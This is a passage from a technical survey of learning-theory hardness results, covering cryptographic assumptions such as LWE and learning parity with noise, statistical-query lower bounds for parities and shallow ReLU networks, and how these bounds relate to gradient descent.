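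Even if a quantum attack broke LWE, ordinary computers might still be unable to learn these networks. A learner can be turned into an attack on LWE without a quantum computer, so a fast learner on an ordinary computer would break LWE on an ordinary computer. But there would be much less evidence that ordinary computers can't break LWE, because Regev's reduction from worst-case lattice problems has a quantum step, which Peikert removed only under extra conditions.

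### Local generators, noisy parities and random formulas

The refutation of ETH also limits how hard it can be to break a local pseudorandom generator. Each output bit translates into a few constraints on k seed bits, so finding the seed is a K-SAT problem, which the new algorithms solve in subexponential time. They can also decide in subexponential time whether a random K-SAT formula is satisfiable. These problems therefore don't take fully exponential time, but Daniely and Vardi assume only that no polynomial-time algorithm succeeds. They use the same kind of generator to prove that DNF formulas (ORs of ANDs) are hard to learn, so the refutation doesn't affect that result either.

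ETH made little difference for parities with random label noise. Blum, Kalai and Wasserman had found a subexponential algorithm about 25 years earlier, which runs in time 2^(O(n/log n)). Hardness proofs that start from noisy parities need only the weaker assumption that no polynomial-time algorithm exists.

Some evidence suggests that AI systems have not broken these assumptions. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists results that an unreleased OpenAI model had produced by 7 October, including 40 groups of papers on theoretical computer science. Judging by their titles, none is about attacking local generators, learning noisy parities, refuting random formulas or learning DNF formulas. This evidence is weak because the list covers only one company and predates the announcement about ETH.

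### If an assumption fails

If someone broke one of these assumptions, the proofs that rely on it would no longer show that learning is hard, but we wouldn't necessarily have a practical learning algorithm. The proofs show how to turn a fast learner into a fast attack, and the reverse is usually not possible. For example, a fast algorithm for LWE could use examples from Klivans and Sherstov's networks to recover the secret key, and with it all the weights. But it wouldn't help learn the many other networks with the same architecture whose weights don't come from a key. Those might still be hard to learn, and it might be possible to prove this from another assumption.

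P = NP would be different, because the bit-by-bit search would then find the weights of any network. The resulting learner could still be too slow to use. The network with 1,000 weights has 32,000 unknown bits. If the algorithm for each question took n¹⁰ steps, where n is the number of unknown bits, the first question alone would take about 10⁴⁵ steps, or more than 10¹⁹ years on a machine that performed 10¹⁸ steps a second.

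## What is out of reach for an algorithm that sees only averages over the data?

Theorems about statistical queries apply to a learner that receives only approximate averages over the data, never individual examples. Because their proofs rely on this restriction rather than on assumptions about which problems are hard, the theorems would hold even if P = NP.

### Statistical queries

Kearns introduced this kind of learner in the 1990s in *Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning from Statistical Queries*. The learner chooses a function q(x, y) of an input and its label, and a tolerance τ. An oracle, an idealised source of answers, returns the average of q(x, f(x)) over the input distribution with an error of at most τ, where f is the function being learned. For example, a learner might ask how often the first bit is 1 and the label is positive. If the true value is 0.30 and τ is 0.01, the oracle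 may return any number from 0.29 to 0.31, and the learner must succeed whichever it gets.

Kearns's queries are yes-or-no questions about an example. Later definitions, such as the one in *Computationally Efficient Replicable Learning of Parities and Applications* (2026), allow any function with values in a bounded range, here taken to be −1 to 1. An efficient learner makes polynomially many queries, each using a function that is quick to evaluate, with 1/τ at most polynomial.

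Because of the condition on τ, a learner with ordinary examples can estimate each average itself instead of querying the oracle. By a standard bound on sample averages, about 244,000 examples are enough to answer a thousand queries, fixed in advance, with 99% confidence that every answer is within 0.01 of the true average. Every class that is efficiently learnable from statistical queries is therefore efficiently PAC learnable.

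Kearns wanted a general way to build algorithms that tolerate wrong labels. The usual method for learning a conjunction deletes every literal that is false on some positive example, so a single negative example mislabelled as positive can make it delete a literal that belongs to the target. A statistical-query learner instead gets an estimate, within a tolerance of ε/(4n), of the probability that the literal is false and the label is positive, for each of the 2n literals. It deletes the literals whose estimates exceed ε/(4n). It keeps all the target's literals, because their true probability is 0. Any other literal it keeps has a true probability of at most ε/(2n), so together the kept literals cause an error of at most ε.

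Averages are enough for many other methods too. Suppose the inputs are equally likely to point in any direction and the target is a halfspace whose boundary passes through the origin. The fraction of inputs on which the target disagrees with another such halfspace is the angle between their weight vectors divided by 180 degrees. Kearns's learner queries this fraction for n independent directions and reconstructs the target's direction from the answers. He also found versions of algorithms for rectangles in high dimensions, decision lists and circuits with few layers that use only averages, and concluded that the model covers almost every class then known to be efficiently learnable. The notable exception was parities.

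### Queries about correlation

A correlational statistical query is a request for the average of the label times a function h(x) of the input. The gradient of the squared loss depends on the labels only through averages of this form, and the algorithms that learn narrow ReLU networks from Hermite moments use only such averages.

When the labels are +1 and −1, any statistical query splits into a part that ignores the label and a correlational part. Reyzin (2020), in *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms*, credits this observation to Bshouty and Feldman. Let

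g(x) = ½[q(x, 1) + q(x, −1)] and h(x) = ½[q(x, 1) − q(x, −1)].

Then q(x, y) = g(x) + y·h(x), as one can check by setting y to 1 and to −1, so

E[q(x, f(x))] = E[g(x)] + E[f(x)h(x)].

A learner that knows the input distribution can compute the label-free part of a query, E[g(x)], without the oracle, so general queries give it no more power than correlational ones. If the distribution is unknown, the label-free part can provide useful information about it. Reyzin cites a proof by Feldman that halfspaces are learnable on every distribution from general queries but not from correlational ones. The split also depends on there being only two labels, because a query on real-valued labels can involve, for example, the square of the label.

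The same formula explains why these algorithms tolerate noise. If each label flips with probability η, E[g(x)] stays the same and the correlation shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2η. With 20% of the labels wrong, a true correlation of 0.5 appears as 0.3, and dividing by 0.6 restores it. The division also magnifies sampling errors, so the learner needs about 2.8 times as many examples for the same tolerance. If the noise rate is unknown, the learner can try a range of values and keep the predictor that best fits the noisy data. Kearns used this approach to prove that every class efficiently learnable from statistical queries is efficiently learnable with random label noise at any rate below one half.

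### Why parities are out of reach

For a set S of bit positions, let χ_S(x) be +1 if an even number of the bits of x at those positions are 1, and −1 if an odd number are. There are 2ⁿ such functions on n bits. The inputs are uniformly random, and the labels are exact.

Any two different parities are uncorrelated. The product χ_S(x)χ_T(x) is a parity over the positions in exactly one of S and T, because positions in both contribute twice and cancel. Since S and T differ, there is at least one such position, and flipping the bit there changes the sign of the product. The inputs therefore fall into pairs whose products cancel, so the average over all inputs is 0.

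As a result, no bounded function can correlate with many parities at once. Let h have values between −1 and 1, and let c_S = E[h(x)χ_S(x)] be its correlation with χ_S. A squared quantity has a nonnegative average, so

0 ≤ E[(h(x) − Σ c_S χ_S(x))²] = E[h(x)²] − Σ c_S²,

where the sums run over all S. The cross terms vanish because different parities are uncorrelated. The squared correlations therefore add up to at most E[h(x)²], which is at most 1. (They add up to exactly E[h(x)²], which is Parseval's identity, but the proof needs only the inequality.) Each correlation larger than τ in absolute value contributes more than τ² to the sum, so there are fewer than 1/τ² of them.

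Suppose the oracle answers every query with E[g(x)], which would be correct if the labels were uniformly random. If the target is χ_S, the true answer is E[g(x)] + c_S, so the oracle's answer is within the tolerance unless |c_S| > τ. Each query therefore rules out fewer than 1/τ² possible targets.

With n = 100 and τ = 0.001, a query excludes fewer than a million parities out of about 1.27 × 10³⁰. A learner needs about 1.27 × 10²⁴ queries to narrow them down to one. That would take about 40 million years at a billion queries a second.

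Weak learning is no easier. Suppose a learner stops after 10²³ queries, which exclude fewer than 10²⁹ parities, or 8% of the total. On every other parity, the learner gets the same answers and returns the same predictor. Since the predictor is also a bounded function, fewer than a million parities correlate with it above 0.001, which corresponds to 50.05% accuracy. So for about 92% of targets, the learner does essentially no better than guessing. Randomizing the learner does not help on average, because this count holds for every outcome of its coin tosses.

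Kearns's original proof was slightly different. He calculated that when a parity is chosen at random, the true answer to any fixed yes-or-no query has a variance of at most 1/2ⁿ⁺², so almost every parity gives nearly the same answer.

A learner could ask for a smaller tolerance, but it would then need more examples per query. Finding the parity with tolerance τ takes at least about 2ⁿτ² queries, and estimating one average to within τ takes on the order of 1/τ² examples. If each query uses fresh examples, the learner needs at least on the order of 2ⁿ examples in total, whatever the tolerance.

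The result holds even if the oracle does not always return the least helpful answer. Reyzin describes an honest oracle, which draws fresh random examples for each query and returns their average. Yang proved that a learner using this oracle still needs a total number of examples at least proportional to 2ⁿ to learn parities.

The difficulty depends on how many parities are possible. If the learner knows that the target uses exactly three of 100 bits, there are 161,700 candidates. It can query the target's correlation with each one at a tolerance of 0.4, and only the correct candidate will give an answer above 0.5. With ten bits there are about 1.7 × 10¹³ candidates, so a learner with τ = 0.001 needs about 17 million queries. When the number of bits k is fixed, the number of candidates grows like nᵏ, which is polynomial in n, but if k grows with n, the number of candidates grows faster than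 any polynomial.

### Statistical dimension

The argument also works for functions that are only nearly uncorrelated. In 1994, Blum, Furst, Jackson, Kearns, Mansour and Rudich defined the statistical query dimension of a class on a given input distribution. It is the largest d for which the class contains d functions with pairwise correlations of at most 1/d in absolute value. On uniform bits, the class of all parities has dimension 2ⁿ.

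Reyzin presents a short proof by Szörényi that a large dimension makes correlational queries ineffective. Take d such functions with values ±1, and suppose that a of them have a correlation of at least τ with a query function h. The sum of these a functions then has a correlation of at least aτ with h. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

(aτ)² ≤ E[(f₁(x) + … + f_a(x))²] ≤ a + a²/d.

On the right, the square of each function contributes 1, and there are fewer than a² cross terms, each contributing at most 1/d. Rearranging gives a ≤ d/(dτ² − 1), provided that dτ² > 1. The same bound holds for correlations of −τ or below, so a query excludes at most twice that many functions, and the learner needs about (dτ² − 1)/2 queries.

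If the dimension d is small, weak learning is possible. The learner lists as many functions from the class as it can with pairwise correlations of at most 1/(d + 1). By the definition of d, the list contains at most d functions. Since no other function can be added, the target is either on the list or has a correlation above 1/(d + 1) with a function on it. The learner can find that function by querying the target's correlation with each function on the list, and then use it to predict better than chance.

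But a small dimension does not guarantee high accuracy. One example is the class of functions that are true when the first bit is 1 and otherwise equal a parity of the remaining bits. Any two of them agree on three quarters of all inputs, so the dimension is tiny. A learner can be right 75% of the time by answering true when the first bit is 1 and guessing otherwise. To do noticeably better, it would have to learn the parity.

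Many natural classes have a large dimension because they contain many parities. A decision tree reads one input bit at each node and branches on its value. A tree with 1,023 nodes can compute the parity of any ten bits, and there are about 3.3 × 10²³ ways to choose ten bits from 1,024. With τ = 0.001, learning such trees on uniform bits takes at least about 10¹⁷ queries. DNF formulas with 512 terms can compute the same parities, so the bound applies to them too. It also extends to neural networks that can compute parities. Unlike Daniely and Vardi's hardness proof for DNF formulas, this bound does not depend on local pseudorandom generators.

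Feldman and colleagues extended the statistical-query model beyond labelled examples in *Statistical Algorithms and a Lower Bound for Detecting Planted Clique* (2012). In their version, the algorithm must find out which distribution produced the data, and it can query the average of any bounded function of a data point. In a planted clique problem, for example, it must find a group of vertices, all joined to one another, hidden in an otherwise random graph.

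In this setting, one compares each candidate distribution with a common reference distribution. If a data point z is r(z) times as likely under a candidate as under the reference, the candidate changes the average of a query q by

E[q(z)(r(z) − 1)],

where the average is over the reference distribution. The functions r(z) − 1 now take the place of the target functions, and if most pairs of them are nearly uncorrelated, each query again excludes few candidates. For parities, the reference is a uniform input with a coin-toss label y. Under the target χ_S, a correctly labelled example is twice as likely and a wrongly labelled one is impossible, so r(x, y) − 1 = yχ_S(x), and the general formula gives the same correlations as before.

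*Computational complexity of deep learning* (Barak, Carrell and Favero, 2024) includes statistical query complexity among several proxies for computational hardness in problems with a hidden structure. This proxy is wrong for parities with exact labels.

### Gaussian elimination

Parities are nevertheless easy to learn from noiseless examples, because Gaussian elimination modulo 2 finds the target set. Let s₁, s₂ and s₃ be 1 for the positions in the set and 0 for the others, and write the label as 1 if the parity is odd and 0 if it is even. Suppose input 110 has label 1, 011 has label 1 and 111 has label 0:

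- s₁ + s₂ = 1
- s₂ + s₃ = 1
- s₁ + s₂ + s₃ = 0

Adding the first equation to the last gives s₃ = 1. Then s₂ = 0 and s₁ = 1, so the target is the parity of the first and third bits.

Abbe and Sandon (2018) note in *Provable limitations of deep learning* that Gaussian elimination needs only slightly more than n examples to learn a parity on n bits. With 100 bits and 110 examples, the chance that any wrong parity fits all the examples is below one in a thousand. This follows from the counting bound for finite classes, because every wrong parity has an error of ½. Elimination then takes roughly a million elementary steps.

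Thus 110 examples contain enough information to identify a target that would take about 10²⁴ statistical queries to find. Gaussian elimination finds it by adding particular examples together so that unwanted terms cancel exactly, which a learner that sees only averages cannot do. The LLL attack on the noise-free cosine neuron also combines individual examples with exact labels, so it is not a statistical-query algorithm either. A lower bound on statistical queries would still hold for algorithms that use only averages even if someone found faster algorithms for 3-SAT or lattice problems, but it therefore does not show that a class is hard for all efficient algorithms.

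### Parities with noisy labels

As in learning with errors, Gaussian elimination fails when the labels are noisy. If a quarter of the labels are wrong, the chance that 100 equations are all correct is about one in three trillion. The tolerance of a statistical query differs from label noise because it allows error in the oracle's answers and leaves the labels exact. Abbe and Sandon stress this difference because an error too small to matter in the labels can still matter in an average.

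Finding a parity from noisy examples is called learning parity with noise, or LPN. *Learning Latent Algebraic Structure from Ambiguous Set Observations* (2026) states the hardness assumption for a secret that is a uniformly random set of positions, with uniformly random inputs and labels that are each wrong with a fixed probability below ½. The assumption is that no randomised polynomial-time algorithm recovers the secret with constant probability. Learning with errors generalises LPN to arithmetic modulo a larger number.

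The subexponential algorithm of Blum, Kalai and Wasserman also adds examples together, but far fewer at a time. With 100-bit inputs, one could split each input into four blocks of 25 bits and collect about 134 million examples, four times the number of values a block can take. The algorithm groups the examples by their first block and adds one member of each group to the others in that group, which turns their first block into zeros. Repeating this for the second and third blocks leaves equations that involve only the last 25 bits of the secret.

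Each of these equations is the sum of eight original ones. If a quarter of the original labels are wrong, a sum has the right label with probability ½ + ½ · (½)⁸, or about 50.2%. That small advantage is enough because there are millions of equations, and the right values of the last 25 bits fit more of them than any wrong values. Using more blocks would reduce the number of examples needed for the grouping, but each extra round doubles the number of equations in a sum. The best balance between the two gives a running time of 2^(O(n/log n)).

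The method also works when errors depend on the input. According to *Verifiable quantum advantage in extremely low depth* (2026), known reductions turn such errors into random noise when the inputs are uniform.

Cryptographers rely on LPN for both secret-key and public-key encryption. *Towards Worst-case Hardness for Low-Noise LPN* (Aggarwal, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) notes that LPN has less theoretical support than learning with errors, whose hardness Regev based on worst-case lattice problems. The paper gives a reduction for LPN with noise rates of n^(−α), for any constant α below 1. This range includes 1/√n, the rate needed for a well-known public-key system by Alekhnovich, which means one wrong label in a hundred when n = 10,000. The reduction assumes that two problems about error-correcting codes are hard at the same time. *Quantum approaches to learning parity with noise* (Shiu, 2026)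 proposes several quantum methods for attacking LPN but does not claim that they will compete with existing methods.

Even with label noise, some efficient algorithms can do more than work with averages. Reyzin points out that the algorithm of Blum, Kalai and Wasserman can find a parity of some of the first log n · log log n bits in polynomial time despite the noise. There are n^(log log n) such parities, which is more than any polynomial, so no efficient statistical-query algorithm can learn them. Ruling out all efficient algorithms for noisy parities on n bits therefore still requires the LPN assumption.

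## Which shallow networks defeat statistical-query algorithms?

Small networks can compute parities of bits, so the lower bound for parities covers some networks whose inputs are random bits. For Gaussian inputs and real-valued outputs, a similar proof needs a different family of nearly uncorrelated functions, and several such families consist of networks with one hidden layer. However, a real-valued label gives a learner more to query than a yes-or-no label does, so some of these bounds hold only for correlational queries.

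### Hiding a direction in a wave

*On the Complexity of Learning Neural Networks* (Song, Vempala and colleagues, 2017) gives an early construction, a network that adds up a secret subset of its n inputs and applies a periodic function to the sum. The function is a row of bumps, each made from two sigmoids (smooth versions of threshold units). If the sigmoids have steepness s, the bumps repeat every 4/s, and the network needs about s√n units, ignoring logarithmic factors. The inputs are independent, each drawn from a logconcave distribution with variance 1, such as a Gaussian or a uniform distribution on an interval.

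Two such networks are nearly uncorrelated if their subsets differ enough. With 100 inputs, two typical subsets have about 50 members each and share about 25. If we fix the sum of the shared inputs, each network applies the wave to this fixed number plus the sum of 25 inputs that the other network does not use. That second sum has a standard deviation of 5, so if the wave repeats every 1 unit, the sum is spread over many periods and the network's average output hardly depends on the fixed number. The shared inputs therefore create almost no correlation between the two outputs.

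The theorem covers queries q(x, y) that change by at most λ when the label y changes by 1. The oracle's error may be as large as the typical sampling error with t examples, where t is of order s²n. For n = 10,000 and s = 1, this tolerance is of order 1%. A learner that beats the best constant prediction by even 1/√t then needs at least 2^(Ω(n))/(λs²) queries, whatever kind of predictor it trains. The theorem does not rule out algorithms that average over many more than s²n examples, because they can estimate queries more accurately than this tolerance. Ruling them out requires steeper sigmoids.

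*Distribution-Specific Hardness of Learning Neural Networks* (Shamir, 2016) studies targets of the form ψ(⟨w\*, x⟩), where ψ has period 1 and w\* has a random direction. The inputs can follow any sufficiently smooth distribution, including Gaussians and mixtures of Gaussians. The cryptographic proofs about periodic neurons use the same kind of function.

Suppose the target is cos(2π⟨w\*, x⟩), the inputs are standard Gaussian, and the learner adjusts w in cos(2π⟨w, x⟩) to reduce the squared error. Unless w is close to 0, w\* or −w\*, the average squared error is almost exactly 1. At a distance of 1 from w\*, it is typically less than three billionths below 1. The error surface has a maximum at 0, and its only local minima are the global ones at w\* and −w\*, but it is so flat elsewhere that the gradient gives almost no information about where these minima are.

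Shamir proves this for every differentiable family of predictors, including larger networks. If w\* has length 2r and the inputs are Gaussian, the part of the gradient that depends on the direction of w\* has variance of order at most e^(−Ω(min(n, r²))), relative to the size of the predictor's own gradients. Suppose an oracle returns each gradient with an error of up to ε, the cube root of this bound. Then for most directions of w\*, a learner that takes far fewer than 1/ε steps ends up with a predictor that doesn't depend on w\*. The theorem covers only algorithms that use gradients of the squared error, whereas Song, Vempala and colleagues also allow other queries.

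### Simple inputs or simple targets

The periodic targets show that a simple input distribution does not make learning easy. Shamir also proves a hardness result for each individual network in a large class, so a simple target does not make learning easy either. Each network sums the outputs of several ReLUs and clips the result to [0, 1]. The weight vectors need only be linearly independent, and the number of ReLUs must grow with n, however slowly.

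Any single function is trivially learnable, so the theorem has to restrict the algorithm. It applies to linearly invariant algorithms, whose predictions stay the same if all the inputs are multiplied by the same invertible matrix. Gradient descent has this property if the data are first whitened, so that the coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance.

Suppose such an algorithm could learn one particular network, with weight vectors wᵢ\*, on every input distribution. For any other network in the class, with weight vectors wᵢ, some invertible matrix M satisfies ⟨wᵢ, x⟩ = ⟨wᵢ\*, Mx⟩ for all i, so the second network labels x as the first labels Mx. The algorithm would succeed on the inputs Mx and, by invariance, on x too. It could therefore learn every network in the class on every distribution, which no efficient algorithm can do if random K-SAT formulas are hard to refute.

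Shamir concludes that explaining why gradient methods work requires assumptions about both the inputs and the target. His argument has two halves, and only the one about periodic targets holds without an unproved hardness assumption.

### One ReLU for every sign pattern

*Superpolynomial Lower Bounds for Learning One-Layer Neural Networks using Gradient Descent* (Goel, Gollakota and colleagues, 2020) gives a hard family of networks that needs neither steep units nor biases. Each network is defined by a set of k input coordinates and has one ReLU for each of the 2ᵏ ways to put plus and minus signs on them. Each ReLU receives the signed sum of the coordinates, divided by √k. The network adds the outputs of the ReLUs whose patterns have an even number of minus signs and subtracts the others.

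For k = 2 and coordinates x₁ and x₂, the four ReLUs combine into

g(x) = (|x₁ + x₂| − |x₁ − x₂|) / √2.

At (3, 1) this is (4 − 2)/√2, or about 1.41. At (−3, 1) it is about −1.41, and at (−3, −1) it is about 1.41. Like a parity, the output changes sign whenever one of the chosen coordinates does.

The same holds for any k. Flipping the sign of a chosen coordinate only rearranges the sign patterns, and each pattern swaps places with one of opposite parity. Flipping any other coordinate has no effect. (With ReLUs, k has to be even, because for odd k above 1 the units cancel completely.)

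As with parities, networks for two different sets S and T of the same size are therefore exactly uncorrelated. Flipping the sign of a coordinate that is in S but not in T reverses the sign of the product of the two networks' outputs, but leaves the Gaussian distribution unchanged. The same argument works for any input distribution with this symmetry.

The bound then follows as it did for parities. With 1,024 inputs and k = 10, each network has 1,024 ReLUs. If the networks are scaled so that their average squared output is 1, a learner needs more than 10¹⁷ correlational queries with tolerance 0.001, the same count as for parities of ten bits.

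A network of this kind with m hidden units uses k = log₂ m coordinates, and learning the family takes n^(Ω(log m)) correlational queries, even with a tolerance of n^(−Ω(log m)). When k is proportional to log n, the network has polynomial size but the number of queries is superpolynomial, at n^(Ω(log n)). Goel and colleagues also had to show that the outputs are not negligible, since otherwise the constant 0 would be a good predictor. Before any rescaling, the typical output is at least e^(−O(k)), which is only polynomially small when k is proportional to log n.

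The result rules out every polynomial-time method that fits these networks by following sufficiently accurate estimates of the gradient of the average squared error, including methods that train a much larger network. Unlike the bound for waves, it holds for every inverse-polynomial tolerance.

### Alternating units around a circle

In the same year, Diakonikolas, Kane, Kontonis and Zarifis proved a stronger bound in *Algorithms and SQ Lower Bounds for PAC Learning One-Hidden-Layer ReLU Networks* (2020). The exponent in their bound is proportional to the number of hidden units, m, while the exponent in Goel and colleagues' bound grows only like log m.

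Their hard networks depend on a hidden plane in n-dimensional space. The weight vectors of the m units point in m evenly spaced directions around a circle in that plane, and the output weights alternate between +1 and −1. With eight units, opposite ReLUs combine into absolute values, and the network computes

f(a, b) = |a| + |b| − |a + b|/√2 − |a − b|/√2,

where a and b are the input's coordinates in the plane.

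Turning the plane by 45 degrees swaps the positive and negative units, so f changes sign. Around a circle, f therefore consists only of waves that repeat at least four times per turn. The waves in a polynomial in a and b of degree below 4 repeat at most three times per turn, so f is uncorrelated with every such polynomial. With m units, where m is a multiple of four, f is uncorrelated with every polynomial of degree below m/2.

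Networks with different hidden planes are therefore almost uncorrelated. If c is the cosine of the smallest angle between two planes, the correlation between the degree-j parts of the two functions shrinks at least as fast as cʲ, and the lowest j here is m/2. In 10,000 dimensions, two random planes typically have a c of a few hundredths. For c = 0.03 and m = 16 units, the correlation is at most 0.03⁸, which is less than one part in a trillion.

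High-dimensional space has room for exponentially many planes that are nearly perpendicular in this sense. A correlational learner therefore needs either exponentially many queries or a tolerance of at most n^(−Ω(m)), which takes n^(Ω(m)) examples to achieve. Diakonikolas and Kane's correlational algorithm runs in time (nm/ε)^(O(m)) for m units, so it is close to the best possible of its kind.

### Why positive weights help

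Both constructions depend on cancellation between units with positive and negative output weights. This is easiest to see in the simplest of the Hermite moments that algorithms for narrow networks use. For output weights λᵢ and unit weight vectors uᵢ, averaging the label times xxᵀ − I gives the matrix

0.4 · (λ₁u₁u₁ᵀ + … + λₘuₘuₘᵀ),

where 0.4 is a rounded constant. In the eight-unit network, the four positive units contribute a multiple of the identity matrix on the hidden plane. So do the four negative ones, with the opposite sign, and the sum is exactly 0. If all eight weights were positive, the two contributions would add up and the matrix would reveal the plane.

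When all the weights λᵢ are positive, the units' contributions to the matrix cannot cancel. For any direction v, the matrix's quadratic form is 0.4 times the sum of λᵢ⟨uᵢ, v⟩², which is 0 only if v is orthogonal to every uᵢ. The leading eigenvectors therefore span a space of at most m dimensions that captures almost all of the network's dependence on its input.

Diakonikolas, Kane, Kontonis and Zarifis use this to learn networks with positive output weights. Their algorithm finds the space and then searches it for suitable weight vectors. The search takes time exponential in roughly m², so the algorithm runs in polynomial time for m up to about √(log n). It also tolerates random noise in the labels. Without further assumptions about the weights, no polynomial-time algorithm was previously known even for three hidden units.

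In 2026, algorithms by Diakonikolas and colleagues and by Zheng removed the limit on m. Zheng's algorithm also gives a guarantee when no positive network fits the labels. Apart from unavoidable noise, its squared error is at most about m³ times that of the best positive network, ignoring logarithmic factors and an arbitrarily small extra term.

Other algorithms require the hidden weight vectors to be nearly perpendicular. Goel and colleagues argue that their lower bound explains why efficient methods have needed such assumptions.

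### What real-valued labels give away

With exact real-valued labels, a learner can gain a great deal from queries that are not correlational, such as those that square the label.

The sign-pattern networks are an example. Let y be the network's output. The average of y²xᵢ² reveals whether coordinate i is in S. If i is not in S, then xᵢ² is independent of y and averages 1, so the average of y²xᵢ² equals the average of y². If i is in S, it is 1 + 2/k times as large, because y grows in proportion to the distance r from the origin in the k chosen coordinates. Weighting r² by y² therefore raises its average from k to k + 2, and by symmetry each chosen coordinate gets an equal share of the increase. With k = 10, the averages for the chosen coordinates are 20% higher than the rest. About n queries, capped to keep them bounded, therefore identify S, which determines the whole network.

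A different query, the average of xxᵀ over only the inputs whose labels are large in absolute value, reveals the plane behind the eight-unit network. A large output requires a large component in the plane, so these inputs are stretched along it. In 2020, Chen, Klivans and Meka used this idea, which they call filtered PCA, to learn bias-free ReLU networks with any number of layers. They report a running time that is a fixed polynomial in n multiplied by a factor that depends only on the network's size and the desired accuracy. For a fixed accuracy and a large enough fixed number of units, this beats the lower bound for correlational queries.

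*Gradient Descent for One-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks* (Vempala and Wilmes, 2019) describes a more general obstacle. It applies to any finite class of functions in which two different members almost never give the same output on a random input. Each function gets its own number, with the numbers evenly spaced between 0 and 1. A query can then take x and y, find the one function in the class that outputs y at x, and return that function's number. All examples come from the same target, so the average is the target's number.

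If the class has a million functions and the tolerance is 0.01, the first answer leaves about 20,000 candidates. Renumbering these and repeating the query leaves about 400, then about 8, and then one. For a class of 3.3 × 10²³ functions, 14 queries are enough.

This algorithm is impractical because the query function may be impossible to compute in reasonable time. But the usual proofs of statistical-query lower bounds count only the number and tolerance of queries, not computation, so they can't apply to such a class. Two ReLU networks can agree on a region of inputs, but Vempala and Wilmes note that slightly perturbing the functions in a class makes them disagree almost everywhere. This is why the two bounds for networks with one hidden layer and exact labels cover only correlational queries.

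Vempala and Wilmes suggest three ways to exclude such tricks: allow only correlational queries, limit how sharply a query may depend on the label (as in the theorem on waves), or add Gaussian noise to the labels. For each, they prove that some family of degree-k polynomials on the sphere takes n^(Ω(k)) queries to learn, if the sharpness limit or noise level is fixed.

Goel and colleagues use labels of +1 and −1 instead. They pass the network's output through a function such as tanh to get a number c(x) between −1 and 1, then draw the label at random, with probability (1 + c(x))/2 of being +1. If c(x) is 0.4, for example, the label is +1 in 70% of cases. With two possible labels and a known input distribution, general queries are no more powerful than correlational ones. The bound n^(Ω(log m)) therefore holds for all statistical queries, even if the learner only has to predict the labels slightly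 better than chance, but the construction relies on random labels.

### Two hidden layers

Chen and colleagues proved the first lower bound for general statistical queries on ReLU networks with Gaussian inputs and exact labels. They avoided the obstacle by using a set of networks in which any two often give the same output on the same input.

These networks come from parities, lifted from bits to Gaussian inputs with the gadgets described earlier. Except on a negligible fraction of inputs, the label at z is the target parity of z's signs (0 or 1) times a number N(z) that anyone can compute without knowing the target. Any two different parities agree on half of all bit strings, so their lifted networks agree on at least about half of all inputs. At a typical z, half of the candidates output 0 and the other half output N(z), so a query that looks up the label can't single out one function.

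A parity learner can answer any query q about the lifted network by making one query about the parity. Given bits x and their parity y, it averages q(z, y·N(z)) over all Gaussian vectors z whose signs match x. This average depends only on x and y, so it is a valid parity query. The learner makes this query with half the original tolerance, and the other half covers the error from the negligible fraction of exceptions. A learner for the lifted networks would therefore give a parity learner that makes the same number of queries. Since learning parities on b bits takes exponentially many queries in b, learning the lifted networks does too.

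The bound is weakened by the irrelevant inputs that keep the lifted network's size polynomial, but it still exceeds every polynomial in the total number of inputs n. For example, if the tolerance τ is at least 2^(−(log n)^1.5), the learner needs on the order of 2^(2^√(log n)) · τ² queries. The theorem rules out reaching a squared error below some inverse polynomial in n, but not weak learning. Filtered PCA does not contradict the theorem, because the hard networks have biases and their size grows with n.

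An algorithm with access to individual examples can learn the lifted parities. It keeps the examples for which N(z) is clearly nonzero, recovers the parity from each label, and applies Gaussian elimination. Chen and colleagues therefore give a second proof that starts from learning with rounding instead. The statistical-query bound is again unconditional, and no other kind of efficient algorithm is known for this case.

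In the table, n is the number of inputs and m is the number of hidden units.

| Class | Queries | Label noise | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waves of about s√n sigmoids (Song, Vempala and colleagues) | λ-Lipschitz in the label, tolerance of order 1/(s√n) | None | 2^(Ω(n))/(λs²) queries |
| Periodic function of one direction, weight vector of length 2r (Shamir) | Approximate gradients of the squared error | None | e^(Ω(min(n, r²))) steps on Gaussian inputs |
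| One hidden layer, one ReLU per sign pattern (Goel and colleagues) | Correlational, tolerance n^(−Ω(log m)) | None | n^(Ω(log m)) queries |
| The same networks with labels of ±1 (Goel and colleagues) | All, tolerance n^(−Ω(log m)) | Random labels with mean c(x) | n^(Ω(log m)) queries |
| One hidden layer, alternating ReLUs in a plane (Diakonikolas, Kane, Kontonis and Zarifis) | Correlational | None | Tolerance n^(−Ω(m)) or exponentially many queries |
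| Two hidden layers of polynomial size (Chen and colleagues) | All, inverse-polynomial tolerance | None | More than polynomially many queries |

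## Do statistical-query bounds apply to gradient descent as it is run?

Gradient descent run for polynomially many steps is an efficient algorithm, so the cryptographic theorems apply to it directly. The statistical-query theorems apply only if its gradients behave like averages reported with some error, but in practice training computes gradients from particular examples and often reuses the same examples many times.

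### Gradients as queries

For a network f_w with weights w, the gradient of the squared error with respect to one weight wⱼ is, up to a factor of 2, the average of

(f_w(x) − y) · ∂f_w(x)/∂wⱼ.

If the gradient is an average over the whole population of inputs, each of its coordinates is a statistical query, and the part that involves the label is correlational. One step on a network with p weights therefore takes p queries, and T steps take Tp.

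Suppose every gradient entry lies between −1 and 1 and may be wrong by up to 0.001. Training a network with a million weights for a million steps makes 10¹² queries. On 100-bit parities, each query rules out fewer than a million targets, so the whole run rules out fewer than 10¹⁸ of the 1.27 × 10³⁰ parities. Errors within the tolerance can make training produce the same final network for all the remaining parities.

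This argument assumes the least helpful errors. Abbe and Sandon, in *On the universality of deep learning* (2020), prove a similar limit for random Gaussian noise. If nature draws the target at random, the trained network is right with probability at most

½ + (J/σ) · (1/m + c)^¼.

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, m is the number of fresh examples used to compute each gradient, and c is the average squared correlation between two randomly drawn targets, which is 2⁻ⁿ for parities. J, the "junk flow", is the sum over all steps of the gradient's typical length when the labels are coin tosses. It is at most T√p if no gradient entry exceeds 1 in absolute value.

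For a network with a million weights, trained for a million steps on parities of 200 bits with σ = 0.001, the bound limits accuracy to at most 50.09% if gradients are taken over the whole population, since 1/m is then 0. With finite batches, 1/m dominates, and in this example the bound puts no limit on accuracy unless each batch has more than about 1.6 × 10⁴⁹ examples.

### A network that runs a program

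Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) computes each gradient from one example or a small batch. With one example per step, the gradient contains that example's details, and a suitable network can store them.

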